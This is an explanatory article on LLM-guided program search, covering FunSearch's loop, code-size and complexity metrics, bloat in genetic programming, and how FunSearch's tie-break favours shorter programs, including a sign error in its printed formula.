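# Biasing LLM-Guided Program Search Toward Short and Simple Code

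## What is LLM-guided program search, and what counts as a short or simple program?

LLM-guided program search finds computer programs by repeatedly proposing and testing candidates. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and code to continue the text it receives, writes candidate programs. An automatic evaluator runs each candidate and returns a score. High-scoring candidates go into the model's next prompt, and the model writes new ones. The cycle continues until the users stop it and take the program with the highest score. The method suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

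The best-known early example is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it to construct larger cap sets (sets of grid points with no three on a line) than mathematicians had known, and to write better rules for packing bins (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, *Nature*, December 2023). An evaluator that measures only performance does not reward tidy code, and the winning programs are often long and cluttered. Researchers can push the search toward short and simple programs in several ways, and the results depend on how the search loop works and how "short" and "simple" are defined.

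### The search loop

One example is bin packing, the task of putting items of various sizes into as few bins of a fixed capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one by one, and each must go into a bin before the next one appears. Two simple rules, first fit and best fit, dominate in practice. First fit puts the item into the first bin with room for it, and best fit puts it into the bin where it leaves the least space. In the standard test data that Romera-Paredes and colleagues used, a bin holds 150 units and item sizes lie between 20 and 100.

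The user first supplies an evaluator and a starting program. For bin packing, most of the program is a fixed template, called a skeleton. It takes each item in turn, lists the bins with enough room, scores each one with a function named `heuristic`, and puts the item into the bin with the highest score. The search rewrites only `heuristic`, which initially implements best fit.

To build a prompt, FunSearch draws two earlier versions of the function from its store, labels the lower-scoring one v0 and the higher-scoring one v1, and adds the header of an empty v2. The model continues the text by writing a body for v2. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples worked better than one and that further examples added little. They used Codey, a code model built on Google's PaLM 2, without further training. It wrote four candidates per prompt, and a full experiment used on the order of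 a million candidates.

The evaluator then runs each candidate on a set of packing problems and returns the negative of the number of bins used, so fewer bins mean a higher score. It discards any program that crashes, produces an invalid packing, runs for more than five minutes, or uses more than 5 GB of memory.

Programs that pass enter the population, the stored set of scored programs. FunSearch splits the population into ten "islands" that evolve separately. Every four hours it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the top program from a surviving island. This keeps the search from settling too early on one mediocre idea. When choosing examples for a prompt, FunSearch favours programs with high scores and, among those with identical scores, shorter ones.

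*Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) describes a general form of this loop and compares it with genetic programming, the older tradition of evolving programs by random variation and selection. Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree of operations, so the natural measure of size is the number of parts in the tree. LLM-based search stores a program as text, where characters and lines are the easiest things to count.

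Later systems keep the loop and widen its scope. AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, can evolve entire codebases, according to *CodeEvolve* (2025), which offers an open alternative. Searches also often make far fewer model calls than before. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) collected 121 runs from four frameworks, which made 18,400 model calls in total, or about 150 per run. A few recent systems drop the fixed loop. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an autonomous agent controls everything in the search except the scoring.

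### A short program from such a search

Romera-Paredes and colleagues printed the following function as an example of a short bin packing heuristic that FunSearch produced. In the paper it also carries a docstring (a description for human readers) and four comments that they added by hand. The working code alone is this:

```python
def heuristic(item: float, bins: np.ndarray) -> np.ndarray:
  score = 1000 * np.ones(bins.shape)
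  score -= bins * (bins - item)
  index = np.argmin(bins)
  score[index] *= item
  score[index] -= (bins[index] - item)**4
  return score
```

Line 1 names the function and its two inputs. `item` is the size of the arriving item, and `bins` is an array of the remaining capacities of the bins that can hold it. (`np` stands for NumPy, a Python library for arrays.) Line 2 gives each bin 1,000 points. Line 3 subtracts a penalty equal to the bin's remaining capacity times the gap the item would leave, so bins with more room lose more points. Line 4 finds the bin with the least remaining capacity, the one best fit would choose.

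Lines 5 and 6 change the score of that one bin. Line 5 multiplies it by the item's size ("scaling" in the paper's comment), which raises a score that is still positive far above the others but further lowers one that line 3 has already made negative. Line 6 subtracts the fourth power of the gap, so a gap of 2 lowers the score by 16 points and a gap of 15 lowers it by 50,625. Line 7 returns the scores.

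Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and three bins have 42, 70 and 150 units left. The bins score 36,624, −1,100 and −15,500, so the item goes into the tightest bin, as it would under best fit. If the first bin has 55 units left instead of 42, its score falls to −43,625, the lowest of the three, and the item goes into the bin with 70. This is sensible with these data because the smallest item has size 20, so no later item could use the 15 units left in the bin with 55, whereas the bin with 70 has 30 units left.

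Romera-Paredes and colleagues saw the same strategy in several of the heuristics, which used the tightest bin only if the fit was very tight. On problems with 1,000 items, the heuristic they report for this family of data used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 4.94% for best fit.

### Counting size and complexity

A program's measured size depends on the unit of length. FunSearch counts characters. The published function has 439 characters without indentation and line breaks, and more than half of them (223) are in the docstring and comments. Any character count therefore needs a rule about comments.

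Lines are the other obvious unit. The published function has twelve lines, or seven without the docstring and comments. *LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts the lines that are neither empty nor comments. Its system searches for selection rules, the part of an evolutionary algorithm that decides which candidates to develop further. The paper prefers lines to tokens because the length of variable names affects a line count less. Whether to count docstrings is a matter of convention, and the choice can change the count a lot. *Ballad* (2026), which still uses online bin packing as a test problem, prints a heuristic with six statements under a docstring of about twenty lines.

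A token is one of the pieces into which a computer splits program text. Python's own tokens are names, numbers and signs, and the function has 70 of them without its docstring and comments. Language models split text differently from Python and from one another, and they often cut a long name into several tokens. Hemberg and colleagues point out that these tokens matter in practice because commercial providers often charge by the token, and because a prompt and its answer together must fit within a token limit.

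Counting syntax-tree nodes measures a program's structure, not its text. Python parses `bins * (bins - item)` into five nodes: a multiplication, its two branches `bins` and a subtraction, and the subtraction's branches `bins` and `item`. If we count statements and expressions this way, the body of the heuristic has 40 nodes.

Two older metrics from software engineering measure complexity rather than length. One is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It is the number of decision points in a program plus one. The heuristic has no `if` and no loop, so its cyclomatic complexity is 1, the lowest possible.

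Maurice Halstead's measures, from the same decade, start from operators (signs and function calls) and operands (variables and constants). Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of distinct operators and operands, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ their total occurrences. Then

- volume *V* = (*N*₁ + *N*₂) × log₂(*n*₁ + *n*₂)
- difficulty *D* = (*n*₁ / 2) × (*N*₂ / *n*₂)
- effort *E* = *D* × *V*

Tools differ in what they count as an operator. If function calls, indexing brackets and `return` count as operators, and `bins.shape` counts as a single operand, the body of the heuristic has 10 distinct operators occurring 16 times and 7 distinct operands occurring 19 times. Its volume is then about 143, its difficulty 13.6 and its effort about 1,940. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used negative effort to measure the simplicity of programs that AlphaEvolve had written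 to model players of a repeated game, then studied the simplest programs that fitted the data well rather than the best-fitting ones.

### How to game the counts

The same heuristic also fits on one line:

```python
def heuristic(i,b):s=1000*np.ones(b.shape);s-=b*(b-i);k=np.argmin(b);s[k]*=i;s[k]-=(b[k]-i)**4;return s
```

This version returns the same scores as the printed one. It has one-letter names, no type annotations, and semicolons in place of line breaks. The counts below exclude indentation and line breaks.

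| Measure | Printed version | One-line version |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 216 | 103 |
| Non-empty, non-comment lines | 7 | 1 |
| Python tokens | 70 | 65 |
| Syntax-tree nodes in the body | 40 | 40 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 1 |
| Halstead effort of the body | about 1,940 | about 1,940 |

The character count falls by half and the line count by six sevenths, though the program does the same work and is harder to read. The token count barely changes. The structural measures don't change, which is a point in their favor, but they have loopholes too. Python's `eval` function runs code stored in a string. A function that only returns `eval` of a string has four syntax-tree nodes in its body, a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and almost no Halstead effort, however much the string computes, so only a character count would reveal the hidden code.

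Cyclomatic complexity can understate the complexity of array code. Another FunSearch heuristic contains the statement `score[bins > item] *= -1`, which flips the sign of the score for some bins. This makes a decision for every bin, but cyclomatic complexity does not count these decisions because the statement has no `if`. The measure can also overstate complexity. The best FunSearch heuristic for the standard data compares the leftover gap with ten thresholds in turn and returns a fixed score for each range. Its inner function has a cyclomatic complexity of 11, although a beginner could work out its result by hand.

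A search that rewards a low count favors any candidate that happens to lower the count by a trick, and that candidate may appear in later prompts as an example to continue. This can happen without any intent to cheat on the part of the language model.

### Legibility

People usually want small programs to be legible, meaning that a person can read them, say what they do and why they work, and predict their behaviour. Much of the appeal of program search comes from this legibility. *Automated near-term quantum algorithm discovery for molecular ground states* (2026) contrasts program search, which yields explicit programs that domain experts can inspect and analyse, with reinforcement learning, which yields a trained network. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, add that such code is easy to deploy, and quote the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who worked with them, on the programs: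 "When I study them, I learn something." The clearest example of such learning involves admissible sets, the building blocks for large cap sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read one of the winning programs and noticed that it handled its twelve coordinates in four groups of three, and that rotating the three entries within any one group left its result unchanged. The set that the program built had the same symmetry. They then restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, an idea that a list of the set's vectors would probably not have prompted, and raised the lower bound on the cap set capacity from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

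Size is at best a proxy for how well a reader can understand a program. The program that made the symmetry easiest to see was longer than the one the search first found. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) scores the readability of model-written code from textual, structural, program and visual features. This is closer to what a reader experiences, but such a score still does not measure whether the reader knows why the program works.

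### Before, during and after the search

The measures that favour short and simple programs are applied at different times. Before the search starts, the user can write a skeleton that contains the routine parts of the program and leaves a small gap for the model to fill. The model can then add unnecessary code only in that gap.

Parsimony pressure is the general name for any rule that favours smaller programs during the search. The mildest kind is a tie-break, which prefers the shorter program only when scores are equal. A length penalty goes further and lets a shorter program beat one with a slightly better score. A limit sets a maximum length. Zhang and colleagues state one in the prompt, 30 lines in their experiments, and because models do not always obey it, they also weigh length against score when choosing which programs survive. Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits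 data, also has a long history of trading accuracy against complexity. A search can also measure size without favouring small programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve can use program length and code complexity to keep its population varied, which leaves room for long programs as well as short ones.

Refactoring means rewriting code to make it clearer while keeping its behaviour. A person or a language model can do it after the search ends. Romera-Paredes and colleagues refactored some programs by hand before printing them in their appendix, deleting unused lines, renaming variables and adding comments. Because the search is already over, refactoring cannot steer it away from a good program, as a skeleton or a length penalty can, but a mistake in the rewriting may change what the program does.

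## Why do evolved programs grow long?

Genetic programming, which edits programs at random, has produced overlong programs since its early days, well before program search used language models. Its researchers call the problem bloat, meaning growth in program size without a matching gain in score. By the end of the 1990s bloat had whole book chapters about it, such as *The Evolution of Size and Shape* by Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999).

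A genetic programming run starts with a population of random program trees. It picks parents with a bias toward high scores, called fitness, and makes children from them in two main ways. Crossover swaps a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another. Mutation replaces a random branch with new random code. Both edits are made without regard to what the code does, so most children of a good program score worse than their parents.

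### How selection changes the average length

Swapping branches moves code from one program to another without changing their combined length, so crossover on average leaves the mean length of the population alone. Any steady growth must then come from the choice of parents. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, tied their earlier "size evolution equation" to Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology about how selection shifts the average of a trait. Under fitness-proportional selection, where a program's chance of becoming a parent equals its share of the population's total fitness, the equation is:

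expected change in mean length = Cov(length, fitness) / mean fitness

Cov is the covariance, which is the mean of length times fitness, minus the product of mean length and mean fitness. It is positive when longer programs tend to score higher. The equation follows from the selection rule. The mean length of the chosen parents is the sum of length times fitness, divided by the sum of fitness. Subtracting the population's mean length gives the covariance divided by the mean fitness.

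Consider a population of four programs:

| Length | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 20 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 30 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 40 | 3 | 3/8 |

The mean length is 25 and the mean fitness is 2. The average of length times fitness is 57.5, so the covariance is 57.5 − 50 = 7.5. The expected growth is 7.5 / 2 = 3.75, which should bring the mean length to 28.75 after one generation. If the longest program had a fitness of 1 instead of 3, the covariance would be zero and the expected length would stay at 25. Growth also depends on how sharply selection separates good programs from bad ones. Adding 10 to every fitness value keeps the covariance at 7.5 but raises the mean fitness to 12, so the expected growth falls to 0.625.

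Some of this growth may be useful, since a better program sometimes needs more code. Bloat is the growth that continues after the best score stops rising. The equation allows for bloat because the covariance depends on the whole population, including children broken by random edits. If the broken children tend to be short, length and fitness stay correlated even when the best program gets no better. If every program has the same fitness, the covariance is zero and the mean length changes only by random drift. In very long runs of genetic programming, trees do shrink in many generations.

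### Why length and score go together

The equation does not explain why longer programs should score higher than shorter ones. One explanation is that, for almost any score, many more long programs than short ones achieve it. For example, among arithmetic expressions built from *x*, 0 and 1 with addition and multiplication, the shortest that always equals *x* is *x* itself. Four expressions with three nodes also always equal *x*: *x* + 0, 0 + *x*, *x* × 1 and 1 × *x*.

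| Nodes in the expression | All expressions | Expressions equal to *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 4 |
| 5 | 216 | 34 |
| 7 | 3,240 | 400 |

The share of expressions that equal *x* falls ever more slowly, from a third to about an eighth, while their number multiplies. Langdon has noted in lecture slides that, in general, the proportion of programs that compute each function settles to a constant above a threshold size. The total number of programs grows exponentially with size, so the number that compute any one function does too. Once improvements become rare, selection mostly keeps children that match their parents' scores, and most programs that could match those scores are longer than the parents.

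The weakness of this argument is that a search moves in small steps from the programs it already has, rather than drawing evenly from all programs. Long programs that it cannot reach from the current population have no effect. The number of long programs also cannot cause growth by itself, because without selection, crossover leaves the mean length unchanged on average.

The second explanation is that dead code protects a program's score from edits. Dead code has no effect on the result, such as a branch that never runs or a large expression multiplied by zero. Suppose a program has 20 working nodes and each edit hits one node at random. With no dead code, every edit hits a working node. With 20 dead nodes, half of the edits are harmless, and with 180, nine out of ten are. The longer program scores no better, but more of its children keep its score, so its descendants take over the population.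 A related idea, removal bias, is that a harmless edit can insert a branch of any size into dead code but can remove only what the dead region contains, so harmless edits tend to add more code than they remove.

This protection has diminishing returns. Going from 180 to 200 dead nodes raises the share of harmless edits only from 90% to 91%, so protection explains the start of bloat better than it explains continued growth. Dead code also absorbs edits that would have improved the program. The two explanations predict different results if a search deletes all dead code in every generation. Growth should stop if protection is the main cause, but continue if counting is, because long programs can reach the same score without dead code.

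A later theory, crossover bias, attributes the growth to swapping branches between programs. Repeated swaps produce many tiny programs and a few big ones. Tiny programs can rarely solve the problem, so selection removes them and the average size of the remaining programs rises. The theory fits the size evolution equation well, because many short programs with low fitness make the covariance between size and fitness positive. But it applies only to searches that swap random branches.

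### Do language models prefer simple code?

A language model does not pick a random node and replace it. It reads whole programs and writes a new one, so dead code protects a program much less than it does in genetic programming, and crossover bias does not arise. Selection still favours longer programs whenever they score higher. The rewriting can also change the length directly, and Price's theorem in its full form has a second term for this:

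expected change in mean length = Cov(length, fitness) / mean fitness + mean change from parent to child

The second term is zero for branch-swapping. If a language model added an average of five lines to every program it rewrote, the mean length in the example above would rise to 33.75 instead of 28.75. The dispute about language models is largely over whether this term is positive.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models, unlike genetic programming, have a helpful bias: they tend to produce code with human traits because they learn from code that people wrote. FunSearch also searches for programs that generate a solution, and these can be far shorter than the solution itself. For example, a program of only a few lines generates an admissible set of 237,984 vectors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues loosely compared this to a search for low Kolmogorov complexity, the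 length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

Their best evidence is about symmetry, which makes an object shorter to describe. On one problem, three of five runs found a complete admissible set. All three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of the complete sets for that problem are symmetric.

This evidence does not isolate the model's effect, since FunSearch's preference for shorter examples could also explain the leaning toward simple solutions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did replace the model with random edits in one experiment, but they compared scores, not program lengths. The random edits never got within 240 vectors of the full set of 3,003, even after more than 50 million programs, while the version with Codey found the full set in two of five runs. Code with human traits also need not be short. For example, the FunSearch program behind the record cap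 set in eight dimensions tests in three separate places whether the same two coordinates are equal.

Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. They describe a "complexity bias" in which language models tend to write overly long or intricate code during a search and to pile up logic that does nothing, much as genetic programming does. Their system asks a model to combine two parent programs into one. In one comparison, removing the system's length controls raised the median length of the best programs from 43 lines to 80 without changing the median score.

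One of their examples shows how such logic can arise. Two parent programs penalise large formulas, and each changes the strength of the penalty during the run. Below, *s* and *h* are the size and height of a formula's tree, and *stage* rises from 0 to 1 over the run.

- Parent 1: (*s* + *h*) × (0.3 + 0.7 × *stage*) / 100
- Parent 2: (*s* + *h*) / (30 + 70 × *stage*)
- Child: (*s* + *h*) × (0.4 + 0.6 × *stage*) / (40 + 60 × *stage*)

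Zhang and colleagues describe the child as a blend of its parents. Parent 1 adjusts the numerator and parent 2 adjusts the denominator. The child keeps both adjustments and has 15 nodes, compared with 11 and 9 for the parents. But 40 + 60 × *stage* equals 100 × (0.4 + 0.6 × *stage*), so the adjustments cancel and the child's penalty is (*s* + *h*) / 100 at every stage, which takes only five nodes. A tool that deletes unused lines would not shorten the child because all of its code runs, and the evaluator scores the long and short formulas the same.

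The two positions are compatible to some extent. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared model-written programs with random edits and with lists of numbers, and by that standard the programs are compact. Zhang and colleagues studied how programs change as a model rewrites them repeatedly. Code can look human-written at every step and still get longer. The searches also differed, since FunSearch had the model write one small function inside a fixed template and favoured short examples throughout.

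### Measuring code length during a search

In *Code Evolution Graphs* (2025), van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues tracked program size over many runs of three related systems. LLaMEA writes optimisation algorithms and by default keeps one parent, asking a model for one new version at a time. LLaMEA-HPO adds automatic tuning of each program's numerical settings. EoH (Evolution of Heuristics) keeps four parents and makes 20 children per generation. A code evolution graph shows each program as a point, joined by a line to the program it came from. The researchers recorded each program's score and more than twenty features of its code, including syntax-tree measures and cyclomatic complexity. They measured size mainly by the number of tokens, counted by the programming language's rules, because each system's prompts strongly affect some of the other counts. For example, LLaMEA-HPO tells the model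 to list every tunable setting as a function parameter, which affects the parameter count.

The systems worked on black-box optimisation, online bin packing and the travelling salesperson problem. In black-box optimisation, an algorithm looks for the lowest point of a function that it can only sample. The test set for this task had 24 functions. The travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

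Token counts rose consistently during runs of the LLaMEA-based systems, most clearly when GPT-4o wrote the code. Van Stein and colleagues found that complexity correlated with higher scores in black-box optimisation and bin packing, but with lower scores on the travelling salesperson problem. Complexity still rose with the number of evaluations on that problem, even though selection for high scores should have reduced it, so the growth probably came from the model's rewriting. This is the clearest sign in their results that the second term of Price's theorem is positive for language models.

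The correlations do not show that extra code caused the better or worse scores. In a successful run, length and score both rise with time, so they correlate even if the added code does nothing. When a search succeeds early, the correlation can instead be negative. LLaMEA-HPO found a near-optimal travelling salesperson heuristic within its first 20 evaluations and never improved on it, so any later, longer program could at best have matched it. The correlation also varied with the model. In black-box optimisation, deeper syntax trees went with higher scores when GPT-4-Turbo wrote the code and with lower scores when GPT-4o did.

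If rewriting alone lengthens code, programs should grow even when nothing selects for high scores. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran a search without this selection in *Mutation Without Variation*. They gave a model a small program that steers an agent around a grid, asked for a mutated version, accepted any valid answer, and repeated this 300 times. They did this with 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs.

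The models mostly revisited the same program structures. Their median chain visited about 10 different structures, while random branch replacement visited about 143. Gurkan and colleagues measured variety, not length, but they limited the depth of the randomly edited trees to keep them comparable in size to the models' programs. Their request to the models contained no size limit, so the models' programs seem to have stayed fairly small on their own.

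This evidence is not conclusive because the setting was so narrow. The programming language had only a handful of commands, which left little room for elaborate programs, and the model was mostly asked to change programs, not improve them. FunSearch's prompts, by contrast, present each new version as an improvement on the one before. A model that must improve working code may be more likely to add a special case than to remove one, although neither study tested this.

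In experiments by Gurkan and colleagues, the number of structures a chain visited depended heavily on the prompt's wording and the choice of model. The main model visited an average of 1.7 structures per chain when asked for "a small mutation" and 140 when asked for "exploratory modifications". Over 300 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 stayed in one structure in some chains, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached as many as 225. A claim that language models lean toward simple or complex code is therefore hard to support without naming the model and the prompt.

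Some newer systems try to steer code features directly. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) plots token counts and other features over its runs and can prompt the model to raise or lower a chosen feature in the next program.

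## How does preferring the shorter of two equal scorers work?

The mildest remedy for bloat is to choose the smaller program only when two programs have the same score. Genetic programming researchers call this lexicographic parsimony pressure, after dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.

### Lexicographic parsimony pressure

Luke and Panait (2002), in *Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure*, introduced the method to control the growth of program trees. Suppose a search chooses each parent by drawing three programs at random and keeping the best one, and that it draws these:

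| Program | Score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 25 |
| C | 89 | 3 |

B wins because it ties with A and is smaller. C is about an eighth of B's size but loses because its score is one point worse. With a penalty of a tenth of a point per node, C would have won.

Preferring the shorter of two equal-scoring programs doesn't require deciding how many points each node is worth, as a length penalty does. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying every score by a thousand would change nothing, while a length penalty would have to be rescaled.

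Luke and Panait also use size to break ties between programs of equal rank. A search can sort its programs by score and group neighbouring scores into the same rank. If scores of 89 and 90 shared a rank, C would win because it is smaller. Wider ranks favour small programs more strongly but risk losing some score.

In two experiments, Luke and Panait found that the tie-break reduced tree size while fitness stayed good. It worked particularly well with a fixed limit on tree depth, like the one John Koza used. In genetic programming, a depth limit that rises only when a deeper tree beats the best one so far has done significantly better than the tie-break alone, and the two together have done better still.

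A more recent test combined the tie-break with lexicase selection, which judges programs on one test case at a time instead of averaging their results. It takes the cases in random order and, at each one, keeps only the remaining programs that do best on it. If several programs survive all the cases, it normally picks one at random. *Lexi2* (de Lima, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) used size to break these ties in grammatical evolution, a form of genetic programming that builds programs from the rules of a grammar. On all four problems, the programs became significantly smaller in length, number of nodes and depth. Fitness improved significantly on two problems and got worse on none.

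These results come from searches without a language model. In those searches, a smaller parent directly produces a smaller child, which might not happen when a language model rewrites the whole program.

### How FunSearch groups equal scorers

FunSearch, by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, uses a looser version of the tie-break. It gives each program a "signature", the list of its scores on every test input, and groups programs on the same island with the same signature into a cluster. To choose an example for the prompt, it first draws a cluster, favouring high scores, and then draws a program from that cluster, favouring short ones.

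Two programs can have the same overall score without being in the same cluster. Suppose the evaluator runs three programs in three, four and five dimensions, and averages the sizes of the cap sets they build:

| Program | Cap set sizes | Mean | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 20, 40 | 23 | 500 |
| B | 9, 20, 40 | 23 | 300 |
| C | 9, 18, 42 | 23 | 200 |

A and B share a cluster, and C has its own. Strictly breaking ties in mean score by length would always choose C, the shortest. FunSearch would draw each cluster half of the time, so C would have a 50% chance, B about 30% and A about 20%. FunSearch deliberately keeps C apart to preserve variety, since a program that does unusually well in five dimensions may contain an idea that the others lack.

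The chance of drawing a cluster is proportional to exp(score / *T*), where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the best clusters. In FunSearch, *T* starts at 0.1 and falls steadily toward zero as an island collects programs, then jumps back to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs. At *T* = 0.1, a cluster that scores one point higher than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn, and one that scores 0.1 higher is about 2.7 times as likely.

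The number of programs in a cluster does not affect this draw. For example, a thousand copies of one mediocre idea with the same scores count as one cluster.

### The bias toward shorter programs

Within the chosen cluster, the Python code released with FunSearch gives each program this weight:

weight = exp(−(length − shortest) / longest)

"Shortest" and "longest" are the lengths, in characters, of the shortest and longest programs in the cluster. The code also adds a millionth to the denominator, which makes no practical difference. A program's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. This draw has its own temperature, which divides the exponent, but FunSearch sets it to 1.

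For a cluster with programs of 200, 400 and 800 characters, the calculation runs as follows:

| Length | (length − shortest) / longest | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 800 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

The shortest program is about twice as likely to be chosen as the longest, which is four times as long. If every program had an equal chance, the chosen program would average 467 characters. The bias lowers that average to 395. If the model's rewriting added 72 characters on average, it would cancel this reduction.

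The bias also has an upper limit. The shortest program's weight is always 1, and the longest program's weight is exp(−(1 − shortest / longest)). The fraction is greater than zero, so the weight never falls below 1/e, or about 0.37. The shortest program is therefore never more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as the longest, however long the longest is. A cluster gets the same advantage from a lead of 0.1 points when *T* is 0.1.

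Because the formula divides by the longest length in the cluster, one very long program weakens the preference for shorter code among the others. If a program of 8,000 characters joined the three above, the probabilities would be about 0.30, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.11. The long program would rarely appear in a prompt, but the program with 200 characters would now be only 8% more likely to be chosen than the one with 800.

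Long programs can also outweigh the bias toward short ones because there are more of them. A cluster may well hold one program of 200 characters and ten of 800. The short one then has a 17% chance of being picked, compared with 9% if length did not count. Strict lexicographic parsimony would always pick the short program.

A lower temperature would bring FunSearch closer to the strict rule. At 0.1 instead of 1, the 200-character program in the first example would have a 92% chance of being chosen. The model would then see less variety, because it would get the same program nearly every time it drew from that cluster. A temperature of 1 may be a sensible compromise, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues do not report trying others.

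The released code counts the characters of the whole function, including comments, so explanatory comments count against a program even though they help a reader. If a cluster held two copies of the bin packing heuristic printed earlier, one with its docstring and comments and one without, the copy without them would be about 1.7 times as likely to serve as an example.

### An error in the printed formula

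The formula in the paper differs from the one in the code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues define ℓ as the *negative* length of a program and then normalise it:

ℓ̃ = (ℓ − min ℓ) / (max ℓ + 10⁻⁶)

A program's probability is proportional to exp(ℓ̃). When ℓ is negative length, max ℓ is the negative length of the shortest program, so the denominator of ℓ̃ is negative and longer programs become more likely. For programs of 200, 400 and 800 characters, the smallest ℓ is −800 and the largest is −200. ℓ̃ is then (−200 + 800) / −200 = −3 for the 200-character program, −2 for the 400-character program and 0 for the 800-character program. Their probabilities are about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84.

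As printed, the formula favours the longest program, by a factor of 20 in this example. This factor has no upper limit because it grows with the ratio of the longest length to the shortest.

This is almost certainly a slip in the notation, because the text around the formula says that FunSearch favours shorter programs, and the released code does so. But the pseudocode in the supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues has the same slip, so anyone who rebuilds FunSearch from the paper alone could end up with a search that favours longer programs. The released code is strong evidence, but not proof, of how programs were chosen in the published experiments, because it is a simplified single-threaded version and those experiments ran on a distributed system.

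### Where length does not count

The preference affects only which programs the model receives as examples. FunSearch never deletes a program for being long, and it evaluates islands by their best scores alone.

When Romera-Paredes and colleagues choose a program to restart an emptied island, they break ties in score in favour of the older program. If a search reaches a record score with a 900-character program and later matches it with a 300-character one, the longer program will seed the new islands. The released code also records a new best program only when the score rises, so it would still list the longer one as the best. A user who wants short code can take the shortest program from the top cluster at the end of the search without lowering the score on the test inputs.

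Length does not affect the order of the examples in a prompt either. The released code can draw both examples from the same cluster. The prompt then presents the second program as an improved version of the first, even though their scores are identical and the second may be longer.

### A tie-break on something other than length

The same principle works with any second criterion. After FunSearch found a program for a complete admissible set in 12 dimensions, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch again to make the program easier to interpret, using a criterion other than length.

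The program gives every vector a priority, and the skeleton adds vectors to the set in order of priority, skipping any that would break the rules. The researchers counted the vectors outside the finished set that had a higher priority than some vector inside it. A low count means the program describes the set closely and leaves little for the skeleton to filter out. They changed the score to the size of the set minus one millionth of this count.

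There are 3¹², or 531,441, vectors in 12 dimensions, so the subtracted amount is always less than 0.54. Set sizes are whole numbers, so the subtraction can never outweigh one extra vector. The new score therefore combines both criteria in one formula, ranking programs by set size and using the subtracted amount only to break ties.

This search produced a program with nine `if` conditions instead of four, and the longer program made the symmetry described earlier easier to see. A tie-break on length would have pushed the search toward shorter programs.

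### The untested part of FunSearch

In an ablation test, Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed four parts of FunSearch one at a time. They ran each version five times, again trying to find the full admissible set of 3,003 vectors. One version had no skeleton, and another always used the initial prompt instead of feeding good programs back to the model. A third had one island instead of ten, and a fourth put one example in the prompt instead of two. The complete system found the full set in two of its five runs, the version with one example found it in one, and the others never found it.

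The experiments included no version that ignored length when drawing programs from a cluster, so they do not show whether the preference made the programs shorter or changed their scores.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute much of FunSearch's success to conciseness, arguing that FunSearch can handle very large problems because it implicitly encourages concise programs. As evidence, they compare it with a conventional solver, which must determine the value of every variable. With no extra constraints, the solver found a full admissible set in 9 dimensions but failed in 10, while FunSearch succeeded in 12.

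This is a reason to search for programs instead of raw solutions, but only a weak reason to prefer shorter programs. Compared with a list of 237,984 vectors, a 3,000-character program is nearly as concise as a 300-character one. FunSearch would probably scale about as well if it ignored length within clusters.

A direct test would give every program in the cluster an equal chance of being drawn, then compare the lengths and scores of the final programs with those from the biased draw. This would be easy to set up but would need many runs. The bias is mild and results vary a lot from run to run, so five runs per version would probably not reveal a difference in score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated in 2023 that one run of two million programs would cost $800 to $1,400 with an open model, so twenty runs of each version would have cost $32,000 to $56,000. A difference in program length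 might show up in fewer runs, since each run produces thousands of programs to measure.

### Why ties are rare when scores are continuous

The tie-break suits problems whose scores are whole numbers, such as the size of a set or the number of bins, because many different programs reach the same count. If the score is a prediction error or a running time, two programs that work differently will almost never get exactly the same value.

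In that case nearly every cluster contains one program, which is both the shortest and the longest. Its weight and its probability of being picked from the cluster are both 1, whatever its length. Suppose one program has 300 characters and an error of 0.0313, and another has 5,000 characters and an error of 0.0312. If the score is the negative of the error, they fall into separate clusters, and at a temperature of 0.1 the longer program is 0.1% more likely to appear in the prompt.

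In a search with continuous scores, the ties that remain are mostly between programs that do the same calculation, such as two copies that differ only by an unused line. But rounding can give a neater arrangement of the same formula a slightly different score. For example, Python gives 0.6000000000000001 for `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` and 0.6 for `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)`. A tie-break can therefore still remove dead code and superfluous comments, but it does little against needlessly complicated formulas.

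Testing on more inputs also makes ties rarer, even with whole-number scores, because programs must have the same score on every input to share a cluster. If two programs had an independent 50% chance of tying on each of 20 inputs, they would tie on all 20 about one time in a million.

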